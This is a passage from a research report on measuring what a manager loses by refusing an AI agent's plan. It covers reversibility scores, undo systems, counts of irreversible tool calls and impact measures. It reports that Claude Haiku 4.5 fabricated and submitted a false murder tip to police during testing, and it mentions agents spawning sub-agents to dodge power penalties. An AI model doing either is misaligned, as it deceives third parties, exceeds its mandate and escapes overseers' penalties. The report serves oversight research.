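| After signing with B | 1,400 | 2.00 |
| Day 15 after notice | 0 | 1.32 |
| After the deletion | 0 | 1.00 |

Signing the contract reduces the value of asking more than any other step, but it doesn't change power without price limits. The value of asking stays the same when the agent deletes the history. A manager who sees both columns can tell that the agent should ask before signing or, if it missed that chance, before deleting the history.

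The value of asking also depends on who supplies the probabilities. If an overconfident agent puts the chance of a bad move at 1%, it will value a request after the trial at 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 euros. Waiting costs 1,000 euros, so the agent will never ask. The firm can guard against this by having someone other than the agent set the probability. The firm can also report what the manager would save by refusing a bad move, which doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

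## Scoring the steps an agent has already taken

How much the manager saves by refusing depends on what refusing costs. The supplier example gives that cost for each step, but a real firm has to work it out from the agent's log, which lists the tools the agent used and their results. Database engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1980s with long processes that fail partway through.

### Sagas and compensating actions

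A database transaction is a group of changes that the system makes either completely or not at all. While it runs, it usually locks the data it uses so that nobody else sees half-finished changes. This works for a transfer between two accounts, which takes a fraction of a second, but a process that runs for hours would keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a process into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each one takes effect at once, and other people's transactions can run in between. If the saga fails partway through, the system runs a compensating transaction for each completed step, starting with the latest. A saga that stops after step j therefore runs as

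T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

where C1 compensates for T1, and so on.

Compensation doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state, and often it can't, because other people may already have acted on the agent's change. If the agent announces a moving date, some staff may rearrange their holidays before a correction arrives.

Undoing the steps in reverse order also protects the firm. If the manager refuses on day 10 after notice, the firm should withdraw its notice to A before it leaves B, so that it always has a supplier. If it left B first and A then lost the withdrawal, the firm might have no supplier.

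Some steps have no compensating transaction. Engineers who build sagas call the step after which a process can only go forward the *pivot*. If something fails before the pivot, the system undoes what it has done, but after the pivot it retries the remaining steps until they succeed. In the supplier plan, the deletion looks like the pivot because it is the only step without a compensating action. But refusal stops being effective earlier, on day 15, when every step taken so far still has one.

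### The reversibility ratio and adaptation cost

Zhai and colleagues brought these ideas to AI agents with their four classes of action: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use the classes to define a score for a whole task:

reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools / all tools available for the task

A firm can work this out before the agent starts. They also define the cost of changing course partway through:

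adaptation cost = cost of compensating actions + cost of abandoned work

When a user changes the instructions, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent keeps everything before that step and undoes the rest. They prove that this minimizes adaptation cost if only compensable and irreversible steps can cause a conflict and undoing more steps always increases that cost. If the manager refuses the supplier plan, the earliest conflict is the announcement, so the agent would keep the comparison and the trial results.

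Only the first part of the adaptation cost applies to a refusal. A user who changes the instructions still wants a result, so the agent has to replace the work it abandons. A manager who refuses doesn't want that work replaced, and the hours the agent spent drafting a contract can't be recovered whatever the manager decides. The cost of refusing the supplier plan is therefore the cost of the compensating actions.

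### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. Just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible step, the user gave new instructions that contradicted it. For example, after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue. A second model then scored the result from 1 to 5 against the new instructions, checking the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's own account of them.

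The table covers the five main methods, with 144 runs each.

| What the agent did | Average quality | Wasted steps | Quality when the change was a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the change from the outset | 3.79 | 0 | 4.94 |
| Undid only from the first conflict onwards | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.46 |
| Followed the new instructions but undid nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 2.80 |
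| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 2.06 |

Selective rollback discarded far less work than a full restart and produced results of about the same quality, with a difference small enough to be chance. The overall saving was smaller because agents with selective rollback still took nearly as many steps in total (27.6 compared with 30.2) and processed more text.

Of the five kinds of change in the experiment, cancelling a requirement is the closest to a refusal. Zhai and colleagues call it the easiest kind, because the agent only has to send a cancellation notice. It was easy for agents that knew from the outset, which scored 4.94, but agents that found out later and used selective rollback scored 2.94. Learning late lowered the score by 2 points for cancellations, compared with 0.34 to 0.75 points for the other four kinds of change.

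This is only indirect evidence about refusals, since the user cancelled one requirement and still wanted the rest of the task done. The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, selective rollback scored 2.07 across all kinds of change, and ignoring the change scored 2.08. Stronger models would probably clean up better.

The experiment gives limited support to the reversibility ratio. Selective rollback lost less when the agent could undo everything, but a lower ratio didn't reliably mean a bigger loss. When every tool was idempotent or reversible, selective rollback scored 0.19 points below agents that knew from the outset. The gap was 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. The paper's text gives 0.87 for the last figure, but the scores in its table give 0.44.

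In a further test, Zhai and colleagues replaced the model with a simple script and varied when the change arrived. When it arrived after the script had taken every compensable and irreversible step, all the methods scored between 2.89 and 3.11. This test doesn't measure how well a real agent would recover, but the result fits their argument that no method of undoing helps much after those steps.

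### What the ratio shows about the supplier plan

Suppose each step of the supplier plan uses its own tool, and the firm classifies notice to A as compensable. Two of the six tools are then idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 2/6. It is the same before the agent starts, on day 15 and after the deletion, because it describes the tools and not what the agent has done with them. So it can't show that the manager has lost the ability to refuse.

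One fix is to count only the steps taken so far, and to classify the notice as reversible for 14 days and compensable afterwards.

| Last step taken | Ratio for the available tools | Ratio for the steps taken | Cost of refusing (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Run the trial | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3. Announce the date | 0.33 | 0.67 | 500 |
| 4. Sign with B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 6,500 |
| 5. Give notice, up to 14 days ago | 0.33 | 0.60 | 6,500 |
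| 5. Give notice, more than 14 days ago | 0.33 | 0.40 | 16,500 |
| 6. Then delete the history at A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 16,500, and the history is gone |

The repaired ratio does change, but it is still misleading. It improves when the agent gives notice, even though the notice starts the countdown to the manager's biggest loss. It falls more for a 500-euro announcement than for the firm's 10,000-euro loss on day 15. An agent could also raise the ratio by taking harmless steps. Reading 20 files after signing with B would raise it from 0.50 to 0.92, but refusing would still cost 6,500 euros.

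Zhai and colleagues also infer from the original ratio that n actions will include at least (1 − ratio) × n costly ones on average. This assumes the agent uses all its tools about equally often. After the trial, the formula predicts at least 1.33 costly steps, but the agent has taken none because it did the non-costly ones first.

### A more useful record

Classes leave out most of what the manager needs to know. A better record would list, for each step, how to undo it, what that costs, the deadline for undoing it, who must agree, and which later steps depend on it.

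| Step | Undo action | Cost (euros) | Deadline | Who must agree | Later steps that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare suppliers | None needed | 0 | None | Nobody | 2 |
| 2. Run the trial | Have B delete its copies | 0 | None | B | 4 |
| 3. Announce the date | Send a correction | 500 | None | Nobody | None |
| 4. Sign with B | Pay to cancel | 6,000 | End of the contract | Nobody, if the contract sets the fee | 5 |
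| 5. Give notice to A | Withdraw the notice | 0 | 14 days after notice | Nobody | 6 |
| 5. If the deadline has passed | Pay A to restore the contract | 10,000 | None | A | 6 |
| 6. Delete the history | None | Impossible | Before the deletion | – | None |

The manager can add up the costs and see when the total will rise. From day 15, the record also shows that the firm needs A's agreement, so it makes sense to ask A before paying to leave B.

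The last column shows which steps the firm has to undo together. The agent gave notice to A because the firm had signed with B, so if the firm cancels with B without withdrawing the notice, it will have no supplier. The deletion also depends on the notice, but although A may restore the contract, it can't restore the deleted records.

Adding up the costs assumes that undoing one step doesn't change the cost of undoing another. This may be wrong if the other side learns about the firm's position. For example, A can ask for more than 10,000 euros if it finds out that the firm has already left B.

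The agent should fill in each entry before taking the step. A firm that waits until after signing to look for B's cancellation terms may find there are none. Each entry is also a prediction, and a firm can test some of them by rehearsing how to undo the step.

### When an undo action exists but doesn't work

An undo command alone doesn't make a step reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was saved in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

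Under the third condition, any message deliberately sent to an outsider counts as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. Notice to A would then be irreversible from the first day, although withdrawing it is free. This seems too strict for estimating what the manager would pay, but it does account for an effect that the price leaves out, which is that A now knows the firm was thinking of leaving and may offer it worse terms at the next renewal.

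Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo actions on files, databases and browsers. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second person edited it after that, and the researchers tried to remove only the agent's edit. Restoring the agent's saved copy always erased the second person's work. A program that merged the versions kept that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If the edits were on the same line, the program stopped and left the file unchanged.

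In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted that person's row. A measure based only on distance from the starting state would score this as a perfect undo. The firm could lose orders in the same way if staff have entered new ones in B's system, because A's old records won't include them. The cost of refusing should then include moving the new orders back to A.

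Whether an undo works can also depend on circumstances that can't be inferred from the action's name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. In the version-control program Git, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed during a merge of two versions, the same command restored the files without the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

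### How reliable the labels are

Writing an entry for every action takes time, so firms may prefer labels that come with the tools or that a model supplies. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools with AI assistance, giving each a class from 0 (no effect) to 4 (irreversible). Sufi then reviewed a sample, and of the 148 ratings from that review, only 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

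This isn't an error rate, because nobody knows which ratings were right. Sufi is also a co-author, and for 139 of the 148 tools the review consisted of approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The disagreements are still informative, because many came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and a firm would have to settle those questions for its own tools.

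Tool suppliers sometimes provide their own labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and compared the results with the registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. If a firm required approval from the compensable class upwards, they would differ on whether 61 tools needed it. For 20 of these, the agent could go ahead under the supplier's labels but would need approval under the registry, and for the other 41 it was the reverse. The labels also have no category for compensable actions, which cause most of the manager's trouble.

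*POLAR* (2026) replaces the classes with a graded score for each call, calculated from a structured description of how actions relate. It keeps the cost and side effects of undoing the call visible just before the agent acts. According to Waghmare and Sufi, it blocks calls that score below a threshold. A per-call threshold has the same weakness as a per-action budget, because it ignores the total.

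### How often agents do something irreversible

The largest published count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, made by agents that customers had built on its models. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

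The 0.8% figure depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, but Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable. Small errors by the judge also matter because irreversible calls are rare. If the true rate were 0.8%, and a judge caught 90% of irreversible calls but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the measured rate would be 1.7%, and more than half of the flagged calls would be reversible. Anthropic checked Claude's judgments against internal data where it could, and found that Claude often overestimated how much people were involved.

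Even a perfect judge would leave a bigger problem, which is that Anthropic couldn't tell which calls belonged to the same plan. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and each call is independent of the others, the probability that a plan of 100 calls contains at least one is

1 − 0.992^100 = 0.55

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and calls are independent, a plan of ten calls has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. But calls in a real plan aren't independent, because an agent that sends one email to customers may well send 50. The study is consistent with anywhere from 0.8% to 80% of 100-call plans containing an irreversible call. The share would be 0.8% if every irreversible call belonged to a plan that contained nothing else, and 80% if no plan had more than one.

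A count of irreversible calls would also miss the end of the free withdrawal period, because no tool call marks it.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the agent's harmful action. The rule would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that asked before every call that changed something. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it added only nine requests for approval to the other rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A similar rule for the supplier plan could require approval before the agent gives notice to A, because it has already signed with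 B.

### Approving in advance or interrupting later

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

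Being able to undo a step matters more when people interrupt an agent instead of approving each step, because an approval comes before the step and an interruption usually comes after it. Programmers can often interrupt late without much harm, since they can test the agent's changes and go back to a saved version. But if a manager watching the supplier plan interrupts just after the agent signs with B, refusing is already worth 6,500 euros less.

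Agents also stop on their own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. These figures don't measure how much of a plan Claude had already carried out when it asked, or what the user would have lost by refusing at that point.

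### Systems that undo an agent's work

Few agents have a general way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other information over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. These mechanisms restore the agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The last kind is the rarest and matters most to a reviewer.

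*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and computing environment together, then lets the agent retry using information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. These systems suit work that stays inside a computer the firm controls. They could restore the draft of the contract with B, but they couldn't take back a contract that B has already received.

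Other systems use compensating actions. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it sets up a task, and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. It also describes STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and can reverse them. Preparing compensating actions in advance is useful because the manager could see them, with prices, in the request for approval.

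SagaLLM starts its compensating actions when something fails, and STRATUS decides whether to keep or reverse its changes by measuring how severe the problem is. But a manager may refuse a plan even though every step has gone as intended. The approval software would therefore have to start the undo process when a manager refuses, instead of just ending the run.

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point can also lead it to repeat an irreversible action. An agent restored to a point before it paid B's cancellation fee may have no record of the payment and pay again. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to prevent this.

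### A step that nobody noticed

An undo system can't help with a step that nobody knows about. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

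Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms. A false tip destroys nothing, so a rule against destructive actions doesn't clearly cover it, even though the sender can't fully undo it once a detective has read it.

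Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases it describes had minimal real-world impact. In this case that was luck, because a spam filter stopped the tip and nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

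The log had contained the evidence, but nobody had identified it as something to undo. If an agent gave notice to A and nobody noticed for 72 days, the free withdrawal period would have ended 58 days before anyone discovered it. A firm that keeps a record of undo actions therefore also has to search the full log for steps missing from that record, often enough to act before the shortest deadline.

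## Why the estimates fail when outcomes cannot be listed

A firm can search its log for unnoticed steps, but no log lists the outcomes that a step has ruled out. The supplier example avoids this problem by assuming that the manager cares about exactly four outcomes and that everyone knows how each step affects them. For most real plans, nobody could write such a list. Without one, relative reachability, attainable utility and human power become less reliable, for several separate reasons.

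### The score depends on how outcomes are described

Deleting the history at A rules out two of the manager's four outcomes, so relative reachability is 0.5. Suppose the firm splits staying with A into ten outcomes, one for each contract length. There are now 13 outcomes, and the deletion rules out 11 of them, so relative reachability rises to 11/13, or 0.85. Splitting the third supplier into ten outcomes lowered it to 0.15. Human power is just as sensitive to how outcomes are split.

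| How the firm lists the outcomes | Within reach before the deletion | Within reach after it | Relative reachability | Loss of human power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Third supplier split into ten | 13 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Staying with A split into ten | 13 | 2 | 0.85 | 2.70 |

The firm has lost the same archive in every row. Giving each group of variants a fixed combined weight would remove the differences, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes are variants of each other.

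When states are described in great detail, even harmless steps get high scores. Suppose each state records, for each of many possible events, whether it has ever happened. Once the agent opens a file, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which nobody has opened that file. Opening one file therefore scores 0.5, the same score that deleting the archive got on the list of four. Opening ten files scores 1 − 0.5^10, or about 0.999, which leaves almost no room for the deletion to raise the score.

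Naiff and Goel discuss an extreme version of this problem, in which every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. They give a counterexample to one possible remedy, describing only large objects. An AI's actions might unbalance the Earth very slightly and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to account for which changes people care about.

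In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues showed how much the choice of what to measure matters. They trained a simulated ant, in an arena with a ball, to seek empowerment, meaning influence over what happens next. When the measure covered all 42 quantities describing the scene, such as joint angles and positions, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it had room to move in any direction. In the same arena, it went to the ball instead when the measure covered only the ball's position.

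Plans written in ordinary language are also hard to measure because two different sentences can describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, had language models play a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then reworded the descriptions of each position. A method that counted every wording as a new state had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid game and 0.44 in the puzzle. Using a neural network that gave similar codes to sentences with similar meanings reduced the errors to 0.05 and 0.13. This largely solves the problem of paraphrases, but it doesn't determine whether ten contract lengths should count as one outcome or ten.

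### Goals the manager doesn't have yet

A list of outcomes can contain only goals that somebody has thought of. The trial scores 0 on the manager's list because B can delete its copies of the records. But suppose that a year later, a large customer offers the firm a contract on condition that only one outside company has ever held the firm's records. Because of the trial, the firm can't meet that condition, even if B deletes its copies.

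Turner's game, in which a person reveals the goal late, is meant for this kind of situation. The agent prepares by doing as well as it can, on average, over a range of plausible goals. A goal outside that range has no effect on what the agent does, however much the person later cares about it.

Randomly generated goals can cover some of these gaps, but only if the description includes the relevant facts. To notice the loss caused by the trial, the firm would have to record who has ever held its data. That is a fact about the past, like whether anyone has opened a file. If the description includes many such facts, every step gets a high score. The firm can't avoid both errors just by choosing a level of detail.

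### Late effects and other people's reactions

Any projection has to stop at some date. Suppose the contract with B renews for a second year unless the firm gives notice three months before it ends. If the agent projects only 90 days ahead when it signs, the estimate leaves out the second year.

A longer projection includes the renewal but also many more events that nobody can predict. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, changing who is born. They argue that a measure should count only predictable effects. For the firm, that would mean counting the renewal date, which is in the contract, but not B's prices in five years.

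Other people and systems may also react to the plan. Suppose a second agent, which handles the firm's payments, reads the announcement to staff and cancels the regular payment to A. A projection in which the first agent does nothing will miss this unless it includes a model of the second agent. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out indirect influence on what other agents believe and do.

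An agent can avoid some penalties by creating another agent. According to Naiff and Goel, an agent penalized for gaining power can have the new agent gain it instead, provided the first doesn't control the second. This doesn't avoid a penalty for losing power. An estimate of what the manager can still achieve is less vulnerable to this tactic, but only if the firm's model includes every agent involved.

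Predictions can also affect the people they are about. A manager may be more likely to approve a request if it includes a forecast that they will. Heitzig and Potham list such predictions among the unsolved problems with their method, because its measure of human power depends on a model of how people behave.

### Models that are least accurate for new plans

A world model predicts how things will change after an action, and several research groups have trained language models to do this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, describes one model that predicts what an agent will observe next in seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, web search and Android phones. But the manager may need to know something the agent won't observe. A supplier's website may show only "notice received", and not that withdrawal stops being free after 14 days.

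*From Word to World* (2025) found that such models stay consistent over many steps in well-structured settings but tend to drift in open-ended ones. They also became less accurate when an agent's behaviour differed from that in their training data. This is a serious weakness for approvals, since unusual plans most need review. Correcting the projection with real observations reduced the error substantially, but the firm can observe a deletion's real effects only after deleting something.

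The drift can be fairly slow. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), one kind of model passed 96.8% of checks on the predicted state in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25, while another kind fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. These are good results for text environments, but an average can hide the error that matters, because a model could pass nine checks out of ten and still miss the end of the free withdrawal period.

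That deadline may be especially easy to miss. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these models, describes a 2024 test in which strong models had particular trouble with changes caused by the environment rather than by the agent's action. The manager's 10,000-euro loss on day 15 is one such change. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a firm should still test them on changes that happen while the agent waits.

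*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a more transparent method. The model carries most facts forward unchanged and predicts only the few that each action changes, so a reader can see at which step an error entered the projection. It would suit the supplier plan because the manager could compare each predicted change with the contract.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training may produce a convenient but inaccurate world model and set of goals, leading to "wishful thinking". The danger is greatest if a firm rewards an agent for finishing plans and also lets it build the model that estimates what a person would lose by refusing.

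### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Even with a perfect model, exact calculation is practical only for small problems. As problems grow, human power, like relative reachability, quickly takes too much computation, because a computer has to work backwards from every possible ending, separately for each goal. Heitzig and Potham leave a version for large models to a follow-up paper.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test for methods of avoiding side effects. The test uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Small disturbances can spread chaotically, and there are billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could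 use them in such large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility there six months later. Their agents earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns on the grid had no effect on the points. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells' final positions with where they would have been without the agent's interference.

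The system generated the agents' only auxiliary goal automatically. Each agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the system collected images of the grid. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number, which served as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The system then spent a million steps learning how well an agent could pursue this goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps in the standard setup, the agent learned its real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal.

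The table compares these agents with ones that had no penalty.

| Task | Points earned | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | More | 28% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Fewer | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as many | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

This was an advance on worlds with a few dozen states. Surprisingly, a single, almost arbitrary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so greater difficulty in reaching any one of them can signal the damage.

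The method did less well when the agent had to remove cells or when there were more green cells to avoid. In both cases, agents given a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects but earned fewer points. When new cells kept appearing, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing.

Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals caused more side effects than agents with one, the opposite of what had happened in the small gridworlds. The researchers could not explain this, but they found that goals based on more detailed codes were harder to learn, so poor estimates may be part of the reason.

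The tests were also fairly easy in some respects. The main results come from the grids the agents trained on, and results varied between grids. The agents used a discount factor of 0.97, so an effect 100 steps away counted about 5% as much as an immediate one.

A manager could not use this penalty to estimate foreclosure, because it measures the change in an agent's ability to raise a number that a neural network happened to learn. The penalty may steer an agent away from damage, but it doesn't identify what the firm would lose.

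### Larger estimates since 2025

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids learning auxiliary goals by having language models score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe alternative. After each decision, the system adjusts the weight λ of the penalty:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target rate)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious, and harmless ones gradually make it less so.

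The researchers tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which people have labelled unethical actions. Five small models scored the actions of a stronger one over 100 steps, in ten runs of one game. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% when the stronger model had no penalty. The average score fell from 54 to 49 points. An agent that always took the safest action earned 35. In a separate test on software repairs, the rates also stayed close to their targets.

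This shows that language models can replace the auxiliary goals in a practical system. But the guarantee applies to the average over many decisions, and a firm may change its supplier only once in ten years. The researchers also say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Finally, the method requires an alternative that is always safe. In the supplier plan, waiting is safe on day 10 after notice but not on day 14.

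Song and colleagues estimated empowerment from records of what agents did, without giving the estimator any goals. On realistic websites, the estimates rose with the agents' performance in three of four domains. They had no clear relation to performance in the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the agents struggled mainly with reasoning about prices.

Some high scores were misleading because they came from variety that would be of no use to a manager. On one site, 40% of one model's runs went to unrelated websites, which raised the model's score even though the model was failing the task. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages.

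The estimates were more useful for detecting access. In one test, an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score comes from the approximation. A firm could use such a jump to notice that an agent has gained control of the account at A, but the jump wouldn't show whether the manager had lost access.

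Ji and colleagues trained agents to increase their empowerment in large worlds. Their method learns many different skills and estimates how many an agent could carry out from its present state. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents reached seven or eight of 22 achievements per run without any reward for them. The best earlier method for exploring without rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

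The estimate is a lower bound, because an agent may be able to do things that the method hasn't discovered. A lower bound is acceptable for finding promising states but unreliable for measuring foreclosure, which is the difference between two states' values. Suppose the true values are 2 bits before a step and 1 bit after it, and the estimates are 1.2 and 0.9. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, but the estimated loss is 0.3 bits instead of 1. Other errors could make the estimated loss too high.

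Song's and Ji's groups both measure the agent's own control. Measuring the manager's control would also require a model of what the manager knows and is likely to do, which records of one agent's behaviour don't provide.

### A short list chosen by the manager

The simplest way to address all these problems is to let the manager name a few outcomes, as in the supplier example. The score then depends on a description the manager has chosen and understands. The calculation is also small, because the firm only has to check whether it can still reach each outcome and at what cost. For a decision with a clear alternative, such as staying with the current supplier, this is probably the best available method.

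But a short list doesn't account for goals that the manager hasn't thought of, such as the customer's condition about who has held the records. It also relies on the same projections as a long list. If the model misses the end of the withdrawal period, all four costs that depend on A will be wrong, however carefully the manager chose the outcomes.

Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Tracking so many would catch more unexpected effects, but somebody would have to choose features that stay steady when an agent does little and change when it does something important.

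### Random samples of goals

Krakovna and colleagues suggested calculating reachability for a set of representative states instead of all of them. Estimating the average from a sample takes much less work. With 400 states drawn at random, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.025, however many states there are in total. But the firm still has to work out whether it can reach each of the 400.

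Sampling goals at random can also reveal damage that nobody thought to list, if the damage is broad. If a step ruins 5% of all the goals that the firm's description allows, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one ruined goal. If the step ruins only one goal in a thousand, the chance is 3%. Deleting an archive that matters for a single future lawsuit could easily do damage that narrow.

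A sample will have any faults that are in the model or in the description the firm draws it from. Judging by the SafeLife results, a larger sample may not help if the system estimates each goal badly. A firm could use a small random sample alongside the manager's list to find things to ask about.

### Worst-case bounds

Some guarantees cover every goal, including ones nobody has yet. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the best total the agent can achieve from the two states differs by at most

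(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

In the worst case, the agent earns nothing for the k steps it takes to return, then carries on as before. The most it could ever earn is 1/(1 − γ), so it loses at most a share 1 − γ^k of that maximum. If γ is 0.99 per day, an action that the agent can exactly undo in one day reduces what it can earn under any goal by at most 1% of the maximum. If undoing the action takes 30 days, the limit is 26%.

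This is a strong reason to let an agent take steps that are quick to undo. But it applies only if the return is certain and exact, so it doesn't cover paying A 10,000 euros to restore a contract. If return is impossible, the limit rises to 100%, however small the loss. The guarantee also depends on what the description includes, since including a record of who has held the firm's data would make the trial irreversible.

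### Asking sooner when there is no estimate

If an agent can't estimate what a step would rule out, it makes sense for it to ask the manager first, as it should when a reversibility test gives no answer. The agent then doesn't have to attempt an impossible calculation. Asking also helps with unfamiliar plans if the agent recognises that they are unfamiliar.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a related principle to train a programming assistant to write code only while it was easy to predict, then return control to the programmer. A language model estimated the probability of each continuation, and the assistant learned to write the longest one whose total probability was above a threshold. If each unit of text has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes six units, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48.

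In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results suggest that stopping at uncertain points can save people from undoing work.

A predictable step can still be irreversible. Deleting the old records is a normal way to finish a change of supplier, so an agent that stopped only at surprising steps might delete them without asking. To ask first, the agent has to be uncertain about the consequences of the step, and it won't be if its model is confidently wrong.

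An agent that asks whenever it has no estimate could also ask far too often, since even the reversibility tests by Canonaco and colleagues left many actions unclassified. And if the agent asks before the trial, the manager knows too little to judge the move.

The agent can reduce this problem by asking a narrower question. If it doesn't know what the trial might rule out, it can explain that the trial copies records to B and ask for permission to run only the trial. It can ask about the move once it has the result. If it then can't work out what leaving B's contract would cost, it should tell the manager before signing, because an unknown cost is a reason to refuse or negotiate better terms.

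## Contracts and people who have relied on the plan

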